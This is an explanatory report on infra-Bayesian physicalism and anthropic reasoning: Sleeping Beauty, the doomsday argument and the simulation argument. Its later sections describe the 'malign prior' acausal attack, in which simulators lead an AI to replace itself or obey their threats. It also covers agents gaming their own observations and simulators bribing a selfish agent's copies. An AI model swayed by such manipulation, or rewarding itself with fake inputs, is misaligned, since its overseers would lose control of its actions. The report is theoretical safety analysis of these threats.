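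However, replacing the best-off rule with a sum doesn't remove every oddity. A Beauty who adds up her wakings will pay up to 1/2 for a ticket if the rooms are identical, and up to 2/3 if one is red and the other green. She would even pay to have the rooms painted different colors, because two different wakings count for more than the same one repeated. The jump from 1/2 to 2/3 comes from the way IBP treats identical copies.

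The jump becomes more gradual if chance decides how much the wakings differ. Suppose that the researchers choose each day's colour independently from n equally likely ones. On tails, there is a 1/n chance that the two rooms match and make a single history, so the expected number of different histories is 2 − 1/n. If Beauty adds them up, her highest price is

(2 − 1/n) / (3 − 1/n).

| Number of possible colours | Highest price |
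|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.655 |
| 1,000 | 0.667 |

Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which updates on the fact that someone with exactly your experiences exists, gives these same numbers as probabilities for tails. In practice, no two wakings would be exactly alike. Beauty might notice an itch, a fly on the ceiling or a noise in the corridor, and a few such details are enough to give her more possible wakings than the last row of the table. A selfish IBP agent who adds up her lives would therefore bet almost exactly like a thirder. She would bet as if the probability of tails were 1/2 only if the researchers could make both wakings identical in everything she perceives.

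## Is your existence evidence about the size or future of the world?

In the Sleeping Beauty experiment, a coin toss determines how many times one woman wakes. Cosmology raises a larger version of the problem, in which one theory implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many people as another theory does. Under SIA, your existence favours the larger universe by a factor of a trillion, but under SSA it doesn't, as long as both universes were almost certain to contain somebody. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this dispute in their 2021 post, but they make two claims that are relevant to it.

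One claim is that a hypothesis gains influence over the agent's policy if it makes the agent's existence likely. The other is that a hypothesis usually loses influence if it contains too many different copies of the agent, because everything then happens regardless of what the agent does.

In a footnote, Kosoy and Appel admit an exception for cases where the loss depends only on what the agent does and not on what it sees. For example, an agent might want only to lift its left hand as often as possible. Even in a universe where every observation occurs, its policy determines how often its copies lift their left hands, so the universe keeps its influence. Kosoy and Appel think such examples seem contrived, but a person who wants to keep her promises whatever happens to her comes fairly close to one.

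A large universe is more likely to contain you, but also more likely to contain too many versions of you. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

### Full non-indexical conditioning

The established rule closest to the claim about existence is full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). Neal (2006) proposed it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* as a replacement for both SSA and SIA. Under FNC, you update on everything you know, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, except the "indexical" fact that you are the person who knows it. This amounts to updating on the existence of somebody with exactly your memories.

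Neal explains the word "full" with an experiment whose number of subjects is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. Each subject goes to a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that somebody recorded that sequence, you conclude that the experiment is about seven times as likely to have 20 subjects as 1. This looks wrong, because you had to get some sequence, and because being recruited should itself make 20 subjects 20 times as likely as 1.

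The mistake is to leave out most of what you know. You also know that the experiment has a subject with your age, hair colour, taste in music and so on. Let ε be the tiny probability that a given subject matches you in all these respects. The probability that one of n subjects matches you and also gets heads, tails, tails is then almost exactly nε/8, so your evidence is about twenty times as likely with twenty subjects as with one. You get the right answer without using the word "I", because your memories are detailed enough to pick you out.

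An IBP agent does nearly the same calculation when it plans for a given history, since it weights each hypothesis by the probability that the universe runs the agent's program on that history. If the subjects were all runs of one program and had never observed anything but the three tosses, the factor of seven would be correct for IBP, because two subjects with the same tosses would share one history.

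Another difference is that FNC produces a probability, whereas the weight in IBP still has to be combined with how much the agent's choice matters under each hypothesis. FNC also requires only that somebody has your memories, whereas IBP requires an agent to follow its policy only if the universe really ran the earlier steps of the remembered history.

### From ten places to a hundred thousand

Kosoy and Appel give no numerical example, but their definitions are enough to work one out. Suppose that a universe contains N places, and that each independently has a probability of 0.001 of producing your exact history. The probability that the universe runs your program on that history is

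1 − 0.999ᴺ.

| Number of places | Probability that your history occurs | Gain over the previous row in IBP and FNC | Gain over the previous row in SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 63.5 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 1.6 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.000 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

As long as your history is unlikely to occur anywhere, the probability that it does is almost proportional to the number of places, and IBP resembles SIA. Once the history is almost certain to occur somewhere, additional places only repeat it, and IBP stops updating. The change happens when the number of places is around one divided by the probability that the history occurs in a given place, which is 1,000 here.

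These factors cover only the agent's existence, not its choice. Suppose that after your history each copy lifts one hand. A copy that lifts its left hand has a 60% chance of seeing a prize, and a copy that lifts its right hand has a 40% chance, independently at each place. The loss depends only on the best-off copy, so it is 0 if any copy sees the prize and 1 otherwise.

| Number of places | Probability that some copy wins with the left hand | Probability that some copy wins with the right hand | Difference |
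|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 0.4513 | 0.3297 | 0.1216 |
| 100,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

If the three universes start out equally probable, the one with 1,000 places influences the choice about 61 times as much as the one with 10. The universe with 100,000 places has almost no influence, although it is the most certain to contain the agent. It contains about a hundred copies, and at least one of them will win whichever hand they lift. If the right hand were better only in that universe, the agent would still lift its left. Adding up the different lives instead of taking the best one wouldn't change this, because a winning history and a losing one both occur whichever hand the copies lift.

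So the loss of influence that Kosoy and Appel describe begins as soon as the agent can count on some copy being lucky, long before every possible history occurs.

### A trillion to one

In Neal's version of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, one theory predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. SIA favours the first theory by a trillion to one. An experiment that contradicted that theory would hardly matter, since the chance that someone had botched or faked the result would be much greater than one in a trillion.

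IBP's factor in the table of places can't grow beyond a certain point, so IBP does escape this for an agent with very little experience. If the agent has received only twenty bits of input, there are about a million possible inputs, and a universe with many millions of runs would probably include them all. For a person, the limit is too remote to make a practical difference.

Neal estimates how large a universe would have to be before you could expect a duplicate of yourself. Even if each of your roughly 10¹¹ neurons stored only one bit, there would be about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. If every star in the observable universe had a planet with ten billion people in each of ten billion generations, there would be only about 10⁴² observers. Below the size at which you could expect a duplicate, FNC and the existence factor in IBP both give larger universes as much extra weight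 as SIA does. A person who reasoned as an IBP agent would therefore give the theory with ten trillion species a trillion times the weight of the other theory, unless her choice mattered much less under the larger one.

Part of this may be defensible. Neal separates theories that differ on how densely observers occur from theories that differ on how large the universe is. His example for density is a 1983 theory by the physicist Marochnik, on which planets like Earth can form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains 1% of the stars, and on a rival theory such planets can form anywhere. If the two theories start out equally probable, FNC and SIA put the odds at 100 to 1 against Marochnik's, because it leaves fewer places where you could have arisen. Astronomers then find that the sun lies inside the zone. This was certain on Marochnik's theory and had only a 1% chance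 on the rival, so the odds return to even. Under SSA the odds are even until the sun's position is measured, and then become 100 to 1 in favour of Marochnik's theory.

To decide who is right, Neal imagines beings made of plasma, a dozen of whom live in the atmosphere of every star. Those in our sun notice that one of its planets has people on it. This is 100 times less likely if planets like Earth are confined to the zone, so they put the odds at 100 to 1 against Marochnik's theory. When they learn that the sun is in the zone, they go back to even odds. They have the same information as we do, and they would exist whether or not the theory is true, so it is hard to see why we should disagree with them.

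Similarly, if you find a certain fish in an acidic lake near your house, you learn nothing about whether it also lives in lakes that aren't acidic. A defender of SSA can make the humans and the plasma beings agree by putting both in one reference class, but then the plasma beings have to favour Marochnik's theory before observing anything, just because it makes beings like them less of a minority.

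IBP agrees with the plasma beings, as long as your exact history is rare. Its result also doesn't depend on observers who couldn't have had your history. For example, there are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria on Earth as people. If SIA's reference class includes every intelligent being, SIA first multiplies the odds that bacteria are intelligent by that number. SSA then cancels the increase, because you are not a bacterium. FNC and IBP never produce this increase, because an intelligent bacterium wouldn't have your memories or run your program.

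Considering companions does not help when the theories disagree about the size of the universe. Suppose that one theory gives the universe 10²⁴ galaxies and another 10¹², with the same density of life. Plasma beings who used FNC would favor the larger universe by a trillion to one, just as we would, and would presumably find that just as hard to believe. Neal doubts that anyone's sense of what is reasonable is a good guide here, because natural selection has given us no instinct for the shape of space. He also notes that supporters of the smaller universe could remove its trillion-to-one disadvantage, though inelegantly, by adding a trillion similar universes that never interact with ours.

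Ken Olum, a physicist who has defended SIA, suggested cancelling the preference by making the prior probability of a universe inversely proportional to its size. Neal finds this contrived. A prior that favors simple hypotheses would also partly cancel the preference. Writing an arbitrary number N in binary takes about log₂ N digits, and if each digit halves the prior weight, the weight is about 1/N. But a number like 10²⁴ has a much shorter description than most numbers of that size, so a theory predicting that number would lose far less than a factor of 10²⁴. The question remains open in IBP because Kosoy and Appel haven't settled on a prior for physicalist hypotheses.

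### If every history occurs

According to Neal, theories of inflation, in which the early universe expanded very rapidly, imply that space is infinite. Every possible observer should then exist infinitely many times, including one with exactly your memories. SIA makes you certain that you live in such a universe, whereas FNC favors it only by a finite factor, because the probability that you exist somewhere can't exceed 1.

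In IBP, this kind of universe gets the full weight for containing the agent, but none of that weight ends up counting. The 2021 definitions cover only finite sets of physical states, but a large enough finite universe could already run the agent's program on every observation, because the agent has a finite number of possible histories up to its time horizon.

Suppose that a selfish agent gives a prior weight of 0.99 to a universe in which every sequence of observations occurs, and 0.01 to a small world in which it exists once. In the small world, it loses 0.2 if it lifts its left hand and 0.7 if it lifts its right. In the huge universe its best-off copy has a perfect life in any case, so the loss is 0. The totals are

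- left hand: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002,
- right hand: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007.

The agent lifts its left hand, and it would do so even if the huge universe had a weight of 0.999999. The loss in that universe is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The agent acts as if it were certain not to be in such a universe, although it hasn't found any evidence against it. This doesn't depend on the best-off rule. Using the sum, the average or the worst-off copy would also give every policy the same loss there, because the same observations occur under every policy.

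This has one advantage. Bostrom has argued that in a large enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation, however misleading. Black holes would occasionally emit a brain in any given state, and clouds of gas would condense into others. Physicists call observers that arise from random fluctuations Boltzmann brains. Ordinary mistakes raise the same problem. If a measurement goes wrong one time in a billion, and more than a billion inhabited planets make it, then somebody has probably got the wrong answer. That somebody in the universe has observed a result is then no evidence for it.

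Bostrom uses SSA to solve the problem. Most observers in your reference class aren't misled, so you probably aren't either. FNC solves it without a reference class, if the universe isn't too large. Somebody with all your memories, including the memory of that result, is a billion times more likely to exist if the result is correct. This answer fails in an infinite universe, because such a person exists whether or not the result is correct. Neal admits this and recommends ignoring the problem of infinity for now, as he says everyone does in everyday life. He suspects that either a better theory will remove the infinity, or the infinity will turn out not to affect questions like these.

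IBP gives a selfish agent a reason to do what Neal recommends. Suppose the agent reads a thermometer. A universe where every reading occurs at every temperature makes no difference to its choice, so it doesn't have to work out whether it is one of the misled observers there. It only has to consider the hypotheses in which the reading depends on the temperature, so it can use the thermometer in the normal way.

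The fair counterfactual also protects the agent from some chance observers. If a brain forms from gas with memories of a life that never took place, the agent's policy doesn't apply to that run. But this protection is weakest where such brains are most numerous, because in a universe where every history occurs, something has run each remembered step somewhere, and IBP doesn't require the same matter to have run them all.

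Our universe may well be like this. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) lists several theories on which space or time is infinite, including the open and flat universes of conventional cosmology, and on each of them practically every possible observer exists. An IBP agent that became convinced of one of these theories would base its decisions entirely on the alternatives, however little weight it still gave them. It would accept a bet that paid 1 if the universe was finite and cost 1,000 if it was infinite, even if it gave the infinite universe 99% of its prior weight. This is because, in the infinite universe, every possible result of the bet would be seen by some copy whether or not the agent accepted.

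This may do no harm in everyday choices. The agent would still fasten its seat belt, because there are simple finite worlds that look like our neighbourhood, and seat belts save lives in them. But it couldn't give the usual reason, that more people survive if they wear seat belts. IBP ignores repetitions, so "more" has no meaning when both outcomes occur. If physicists ruled out every simple finite universe, the agent would have to rely on increasingly artificial ones, such as a universe with our laws of physics and an arbitrary edge.

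### The doomsday argument

Your existence might also be evidence about the future. Lacki cites an estimate that 109 billion humans have been born so far, so your birth rank (your place in the order of human births) is about 100 billion. Suppose that humanity will either die out after 200 billion births or spread through space and reach 200 trillion, and that the two are equally likely on ordinary evidence.

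Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you are equally likely to have any birth rank. Your actual rank then has a probability of 1 in 200 billion if humanity dies out early and 1 in 200 trillion if it doesn't. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely if humanity dies out early, so the chance of the long future falls from 1/2 to 1/1001, or about 0.1%. This is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length.

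SIA cancels the shift. It first favours the long future by 1,000 to 1, because that future has a thousand times as many people. Your birth rank then favours the short future by 1,000 to 1, which makes the odds even again. Lacki objects that we don't start out believing that a galactic future is 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100, and then return to even odds when we find out what year it is.

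FNC gets to even odds more directly, and so does IBP, although Kosoy and Appel don't discuss the doomsday argument. Your history includes so much evidence about when you live that only somebody born at about this time could have it. The first 100 billion births are the same in both futures, so they are equally likely to include a person with your history in either one. The people born later don't run your program on your history, unless some of them simulate you, so both hypotheses keep their prior weights.

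If you had detailed memories but didn't know your place in the order of births, any human might have had your history. IBP would then favour the long future by about 1,000 to 1, as SIA does, until you learned your place. But no actual person has ever been in that position, so nobody needs to make the two enormous adjustments that Lacki complains about.

An agent that adds up the good in every human life may still care more about the long future, because there is a thousand times as much to gain or lose. This concern comes from its values and does not change its estimate of the chance of extinction.

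Despite its name, the doomsday argument doesn't depend on our living early in history. Neal imagines a village of a hundred people high in the Himalayas. Visitors tell the villagers that nobody lives higher up, but not whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. By the argument's reasoning, the villagers should be a thousand times more inclined to believe in the smaller population, because a random person is less likely to be among the hundred highest in a population of billions.

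The argument also implies that discoveries about the past should change our predictions about the future. If historians found that another 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, you would have to raise your estimate of everyone's birth rank, and Neal calculates that the odds of colonising the galaxy would improve from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

Lacki regards the doomsday argument as the presumptuous philosopher in reverse, because it too gives extreme certainty about distant places nobody has observed. Some forecasts of space travel imply more than 10⁵⁰ people, and SSA then gives odds of more than 10⁴⁰ to 1 against those forecasts. If astronomers discovered a galaxy-spanning civilisation, anyone who accepted the argument would have to conclude that the astronomers had faked the data.

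In a popular version of the argument, the physicist Richard Gott claims only that we are unlikely to live very near the beginning or end of history. Lacki answers with a parable in which a teacher says that, by the Copernican principle, we shouldn't expect to be at the centre of history either. By that reasoning, we can be 95% confident that the number of people still to be born isn't within about ten billion of the number born so far, which leaves open both countless trillions of future births and none. This reasoning is as valid as Gott's and equally useless as a forecast.

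### Is probability to blame?

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, instead thinks the doomsday argument goes wrong because it uses probabilities to represent ignorance. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so if you spread them over many possibilities, each one gets a low number. But you also give a low probability to a claim that the evidence tells against, so the number alone doesn't show whether you have no reason to believe the claim or a reason to disbelieve it.

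In Norton's version of the argument, a process lasts T years, and you find that t years have passed. You have no reason to expect to find yourself in one year rather than another. He says the natural way to express this is to give every value of t the same constant support, whatever T is. But probabilities over the T years must sum to 1, so the constant has to be 1/T, which penalises long futures.

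Norton replaces the probabilities with a single value, I, which stands for neutral support. Every claim that the evidence leaves open gets I, and a combination of such claims, such as "the end comes in year 1,000 or year 2,000", gets no more than either of them alone. Learning that t years have passed rules out earlier end dates and leaves every later one at I. Norton also argues that the usual calculation fails under its own assumptions. If it shouldn't matter whether you measure time in days or years, the probability density for the end date has to be proportional to 1/T, and its total over all future dates is infinite. Any particular early date then gets more support than any particular late one, but all the support lies beyond any date you name.

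IBP's conclusion doesn't depend on any of this. The agent in the example gave each future a prior probability of 1/2, the kind of ordinary probability that Norton distrusts, and the doomsday argument still had no effect. IBP doesn't treat you as a random draw, with some probability of being this human rather than another, so the factor of one over the total never arises.

You can check this with a case that includes a random draw. A historian living after the end of humanity has a record of every person who ever lived, but doesn't know how many people it lists. She draws one person at random and reads that they were number 100 billion. The probability that her program runs on that observation is 1 in 200 billion if the archive is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. So if she is an IBP agent, the small archive gets a thousand times the influence of the large one, as it would under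 SSA. Lacki also concludes that the argument can work for an outside observer and fails when people apply it to themselves.

Norton could also accept the historian's reasoning, since he allows probabilities where physical facts, such as a real lottery, support them. He says no such facts support the assumption that you are a random sample of observers. His view is consistent with IBP on these points, but he wouldn't approve of the rest of the theory. His complaint about spreading probability over unknown possibilities applies to the agent's prior. He also rejects sets of probability distributions, which IBP uses for Knightian uncertainty, because he thinks they only imitate a logic in which support isn't additive.

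Norton's alternative is a theory of evidence and gives no rule for choosing actions. If extinction next year and extinction in a million years both have the value I, we can't calculate an expected loss, so we can't decide how much to spend on preventing extinction. An IBP agent has to choose a policy, which requires the weights that Norton would remove.

### Evidence from an empty sky

FNC defeats the doomsday argument, but Neal finds that it supports a milder pessimism. He starts from the observation that we have seen no sign of other intelligent species. If one had colonised Earth long ago, humans would not have evolved, and if one had contacted us, your memories would be different.

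Let p be the probability that somebody with your memories arises in the first place. It also reflects how easily intelligent life arises elsewhere. Let f measure how readily civilisations survive and spread, and V how many opportunities they have had to reach us. The expected number of species that would have interfered with your existence is fpV, and the probability that none did is about e^(−fpV). The probability that somebody with your memories exists is then

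p × e^(−fpV).

This grows with p until fpV reaches 1, then falls. More intelligent life in the universe means more chances for you to exist, but also more neighbours who might have prevented you from existing.

Neal gives an example with two unknown factors, each with an average prior estimate of 0.111. The first, which contributes to p, might be the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular. If civilisations never interfere with one another, the existence of somebody with your memories raises this estimate to 0.137, a small case of the presumptuous philosopher. With V set to 10, it stays at 0.111. The second, which contributes to f, might be the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. With V at 10, that estimate falls to 0.089.

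An IBP agent whose history includes an empty sky would shift its weights in the same way if its exact history is rare. In this example, the chance of survival drops by about a fifth, whereas the doomsday argument cut the odds of a long future by a factor of a thousand. The drop also depends on astronomers having searched without finding what they were looking for, which is evidence the doomsday argument doesn't rely on.

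## Can the agent conclude that it is in a simulation?

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument concerns civilisations that might have created us, whereas those in Neal's calculation might have prevented us from existing. An advanced civilisation could have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors in such detail that the simulated people have experiences like ours. Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand does this, and that each of those simulates a million times as many people as an ordinary civilisation contains. There are then a thousand simulated people for every unsimulated one.

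Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that could run them do so, or we are almost certainly simulated. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, reduces these to two: simulated people of the relevant kinds don't greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are simulated. He prefers versions of the argument that don't rely on empirical assumptions, such as how much computing power advanced civilisations have. Evidence about this is awkward to use here because, if we are simulated, every computer we have studied is simulated too.

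### From a share to a probability

Even if 99.9% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, you need a further principle to conclude that you probably are. Bostrom's principle is that your confidence that you are simulated should equal the share of these people who are, provided you have no information about which of them you are. He illustrates the same reasoning with a prison of blue and red cells.

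In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that the principle is false if it covers every property. You may know that 10% of people are left-handed, but you can tell whether you are from which hand you write with. Bostrom intended the principle only for properties you have no such information about, and he thought it was safest when the simulated and unsimulated minds are exactly alike.

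IBP rejects the principle in that case. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss Bostrom's argument, so this is inferred from their definitions. Suppose that the universe runs your program on your exact history once in a brain and 999 times in simulations. All thousand runs are the same computation, which IBP counts only once. A hypothesis can imply that the universe runs your program both in a brain and in a simulation. It contains no further fact about which run is you, so there is no fact to which the 99.9% probability could apply.

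Bostrom thought his argument also worked when the minds are merely similar, and in that case IBP's conclusion is much closer to his. Suppose each life, simulated or not, independently has a one in a billion chance of running your program on your exact history.

| Unsimulated lives | Simulated lives | Chance that an unsimulated life has your history | Chance that a simulated life has it |
|---|---|---|---|
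| 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000099 |
| 10¹² | 99 × 10¹² | almost 1 | almost 1 |

In the first row, your history probably doesn't occur at all, and if it does, it almost certainly occurs only once. It is 99 times as likely to occur in a simulated life as in an unsimulated one. If the stakes are equal, your policy should give 99 times as much weight to what happens to a simulated person with your history as to an unsimulated one. You would act as if you were 99% confident of being simulated, as Bostrom recommends. In the second row, your history is sure to occur both inside and outside a simulation, so the share of lives that are simulated no longer matters.

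People's memories are so detailed that the first row is the realistic case for them, unless the universe is enormous or the simulators reproduce particular lives exactly. IBP therefore does little to block Bostrom's argument for most people. It does block the argument for an agent with few memories, or for a program that somebody has deliberately copied.

### Is a simulated thing as good as a real one?

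An IBP agent has no preference between running in a brain and running in a simulation, as long as the history is the same. Its loss depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output, never directly on the physical state. Kosoy calls this view computationalism. She told Filan that under this view, there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it, so a simulated pipe "is actually a pipe".

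Filan tested this with two worlds, a quantum one that contains a simulation of a classical world and a classical one that contains a simulation of a quantum world. He suggested that the agent's loss function couldn't distinguish them, and Kosoy said that was about right. The agent also couldn't want chairs if physics is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is fundamentally quantum.

An agent that wants paperclips has to choose some model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. It then wants the universe to run computations in which that model contains many paperclips. For this agent, an accurate simulation of a paperclip factory is as good as a real one, so it would presumably build whichever took fewer resources.

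Kosoy acknowledges that people may object to this, but says they may also find it liberating. She says we might all be a simulation running inside quantum strings, and she doesn't see why learning this should change how much we like trees or happy people.

The theory may still seem incomplete to someone who wants real friends, but the loss function can partly capture this preference because it can refer to other people's programs. If the agent lives in a simulation where puppets only imitate its friends, the universe may not be running the friends' programs, and the agent could count that as a loss. But it can't prefer friends made of flesh to simulated friends whose minds are just as complete.

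### When the copies receive different inputs

A simulated run and an unsimulated one stop being interchangeable once they receive different inputs. The following example is this report's own. A universe contains nine identical unsimulated copies of a selfish agent and one simulated copy. Each can save its money or spend it. The unsimulated copies then grow old and need their savings, while the simulated copy learns that money is about to become worthless in the simulation. All ten live to the time horizon.

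| Choice | Loss of each unsimulated copy | Loss of the simulated copy | Average over ten copies | Best-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| Spend | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

The ten copies have to make the same choice, because they are one computation until they choose. Someone who averages over the copies would save, but an agent with Kosoy and Appel's physicalised loss would spend, even if there were a million unsimulated copies.

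The decision to spend depends on both the best-off rule and ignoring repetition. After the choice there are only two different lives, and if the agent averaged them, as the non-monotonic theory allows, it would get 0.35 whether it spent or saved. Any loss function that gave the unsimulated life more than half the weight would favour saving.

The probability that the simulation exists also matters, even though the number of copies doesn't. Suppose that the nine unsimulated copies certainly exist, but that the simulated one exists only with probability p. Under the best-off rule, saving has a loss of 0.2 in either case, and spending has an expected loss of

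0.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

The agent should therefore spend only if p is above 0.8. It needs to know how likely it is that anyone runs the simulation and what the simulated copy would go on to experience.

If somebody switches the simulation off after the choice but before the copy sees anything new, the simulation has no effect. The copy's history is then an early part of a history that the unsimulated copies continue. The loss is therefore 0.2 for saving and 0.6 for spending, so the agent saves.

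### Simulations run by a predictor

Kosoy and Appel have a theorem that their theory agrees with the conventional one, but the theorem doesn't apply if something runs the agent on a history that never otherwise occurs. A predictor may do this by running the agent's program on a situation to find out what the agent would do in it. In IBP, the agent then experiences that situation.

Suppose a fair coin gives a selfish agent either an easy year, with a loss of 0.1, or a hard year, with a loss of 0.4 if the agent is careful and 0.8 if it is careless. In the conventional theory, the expected loss is 0.25 with care and 0.45 without it. Now suppose whenever the year is hard, a predictor simulates the whole easy year to see what the agent would have done in it. The universe then runs the easy year whichever way the coin lands. The best-off copy always has a loss of 0.1, so the agent has no reason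 to be careful.

Kosoy and Appel call this an artefact and expect that a non-selfish agent could avoid it. They propose two repairs without working out either. One applies if the predictor stops its simulations partway. The physicalised loss counts the rest of an unfinished life as going as badly as possible, so the simulated copies would not be the best-off ones and could be ignored. In the example, if the predictor stopped after a week, the agent would again compare 0.25 with 0.45.

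However, this only works if the predictor stops soon enough. If the loss is the fraction of days in the year that are bad, a simulation that ends after 300 good days has a loss of 65/365, or about 0.18, even if every remaining day counts as bad. This is still better than the hard year, so the agent has no reason to take care.

The other proposal is a non-selfish loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality". Such a function couldn't refer to the physical state, so it would have to identify baseline reality by its computations. The 2021 post suggests a way to do this in another definition, meant for agents that care about things they can't observe. That definition counts a history only if the universe also runs the program for the laws governing the agent's surroundings. A predictor that only feeds the agent made-up observations doesn't run that program, but one that simulates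 the surroundings in full does, so the function would count its simulation as baseline reality.

An agent with a powerful computer can also simulate itself, and Kosoy and Appel accept that it should then expect to experience the simulation. Kosoy told Filan that a selfish agent might want the universe to run its program on the experience of a nice bath and tasty food. The easiest way to arrange this might be to type those observations into the computer. Like the debaters who simulate their own victories, the agent might then care little about what happened outside the computer. The theorem for agents with computers avoids the problem by assuming that the other programs they can run are not entangled with their own choices.

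### Memories of things that never happened

A simulator can also start the agent's program partway through, with memories of events that never happened. Because of such runs, Kosoy and Appel rejected the "naive counterfactual", which requires the agent to follow its policy on every input.

To see how these runs would prevent learning, suppose there are two equally likely universes, A and B. On Monday the agent reads a gauge that correctly shows which universe it is in. It travels on Tuesday, and on Wednesday it may have to choose a drug for a patient. In A, the agent remembers reading "A", and only the first drug works. In B, somebody starts the program on Wednesday with false memories of reading "A" and travelling, and lets this run treat a patient for whom only the second drug works. The loss is 0 if the patient recovers and 1 otherwise.

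| Drug chosen after remembering "A" | Loss in universe A | Loss in universe B | Expected loss under the naive counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that knew from the start which universe it was in could choose the right policy for it and have a loss of 0. Reading the gauge adds no loss, and the gauge is always correct, but reading it doesn't help because the memory of reading "A" occurs in both universes. The same problem arises for any memory that somebody might have faked. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent could never learn anything with certainty.

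Under the fair counterfactual, the agent isn't responsible for the false run in B. Nobody in B ran the program on Tuesday with a memory of reading "A", so the remembered life has a gap and the policy doesn't apply to what comes after it. The agent treats the run's choice as an external fact that is the same whatever policy it adopts. That leaves only the patient in A to consider, so the agent chooses the first drug.

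The rule also excludes runs that start from memories of actions the agent wouldn't have taken. The requirement that the agent's computer has worked correctly serves a similar purpose, since an agent can't learn from a computer that returns wrong answers.

These rules don't protect the agent from every deception. The fair counterfactual requires that the earlier steps were run, but not that the latest observation is true. If somebody in B ran the program on Tuesday morning with "A" as the latest reading, the policy would still apply to that run. If they also ran every later step, they would produce a continuous life, which the theory treats as real.

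Excluding the false run also has a drawback. The false run uses the same program and input as the agent in A, so if the agent gives the first drug in A, the false run will give it in B and the patient there won't recover. Under ADT, which links the choices of identical copies, the agent would take both patients into account. The fair counterfactual leaves out the patient in B, although the two choices are the same computation.

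Kosoy and Appel accept this for the sake of learning. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she expected to be able to prove at least some very simple guarantees. If an experiment adds almost nothing to the agent's loss and reveals which universe it is in, that loss should be the same as if the agent had known from the start. The same should be true if the agent can find out a program's result by running it without adding to its loss. She spent most of the year after the 2021 post on learning guarantees for infra-Bayesian bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still had no guarantee for physicalist agents in April 2025.

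### Simulators in simple universes

Bostrom's argument depends on there being many simulations, but a different argument requires only one, provided it is easy to describe. Paul Christiano proposed this argument in a 2016 blog post, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops it with examples. The argument concerns agents like AIXI that use the Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length.

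Suppose that a universe with very simple laws contains intelligent life. Its inhabitants realise that people in other universes may build a powerful AI that relies on this prior. They simulate what such an AI would see and record the result in a part of their universe that is easy to describe. The AI can then explain its observations either by the physics of our universe and the long bridge rule needed to find its camera, or by the physics of the simple universe and a short bridge rule for finding the recording.

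The two explanations predict the same observations so far, so the evidence doesn't distinguish them. In her conversation with Filan, Kosoy supposed that the simulation hypothesis might be 100 bits shorter. The AI would then consider it 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely and be practically certain that it was in a simulation.

The simulators can use this to control the AI. For example, they might make it expect a disaster unless it replaces itself with a program of their choosing. When no disaster comes, the hypothesis is refuted, but the AI has already replaced itself. Filan pointed out that they could also threaten it with something terrible if it ever disobeyed. An AI that always obeyed would never discover whether the threat was real. Limiting the AI to forecasts wouldn't remove the danger, because the simulators could choose forecasts that led people to do something irreversible. Kosoy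 and Appel call this an acausal attack because the attackers have no physical contact with their target.

People still disagree about whether such an attack could work. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* is by a reader to whom the argument has never made sense. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, now takes it more seriously, though he still has many reservations. Solomonoff induction doesn't favor the hypothesis that it is running on a computer, and he thinks this mistake could make it vulnerable to an attack.

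One difficulty is that the simulators have to guess which part of their universe would count as the recording, and they can't work it out from anything they observe. Another is that Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as any program can in a computable world, so enough data should expose false predictions. But that guarantee doesn't cover a world that reacts to the AI's outputs, and it doesn't help if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

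According to *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. Kosoy also thinks the danger is more general, and that it threatens any sufficiently powerful agent that favours simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. Ordinary physics doesn't explain why such an agent is this particular machine, but the simulation hypothesis does, because simulators would have a reason to choose an important AI. A bystander looking at the same world has much less reason to believe that anyone is simulating her.

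### What physicalism changes

In IBP, no hypothesis needs a bridge rule, so simulators gain nothing from offering a shorter one. If the whole 100-bit gap came from bridge rules, the two hypotheses would be about equally likely. Simulators whose laws of physics were five bits simpler than ours would still have an advantage of only 32 to 1. Kosoy and Appel therefore say that acausal attacks remain possible, but the malign hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly likely compared with the true one.

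The best-off rule could give simulators a different kind of influence over a selfish agent. In the saving example, one simulated copy determined the choice because its life could be better than those of the other nine. Simulators in the same universe as ordinary copies of the agent could exploit this by offering one simulated copy an excellent life if it did what they wanted.

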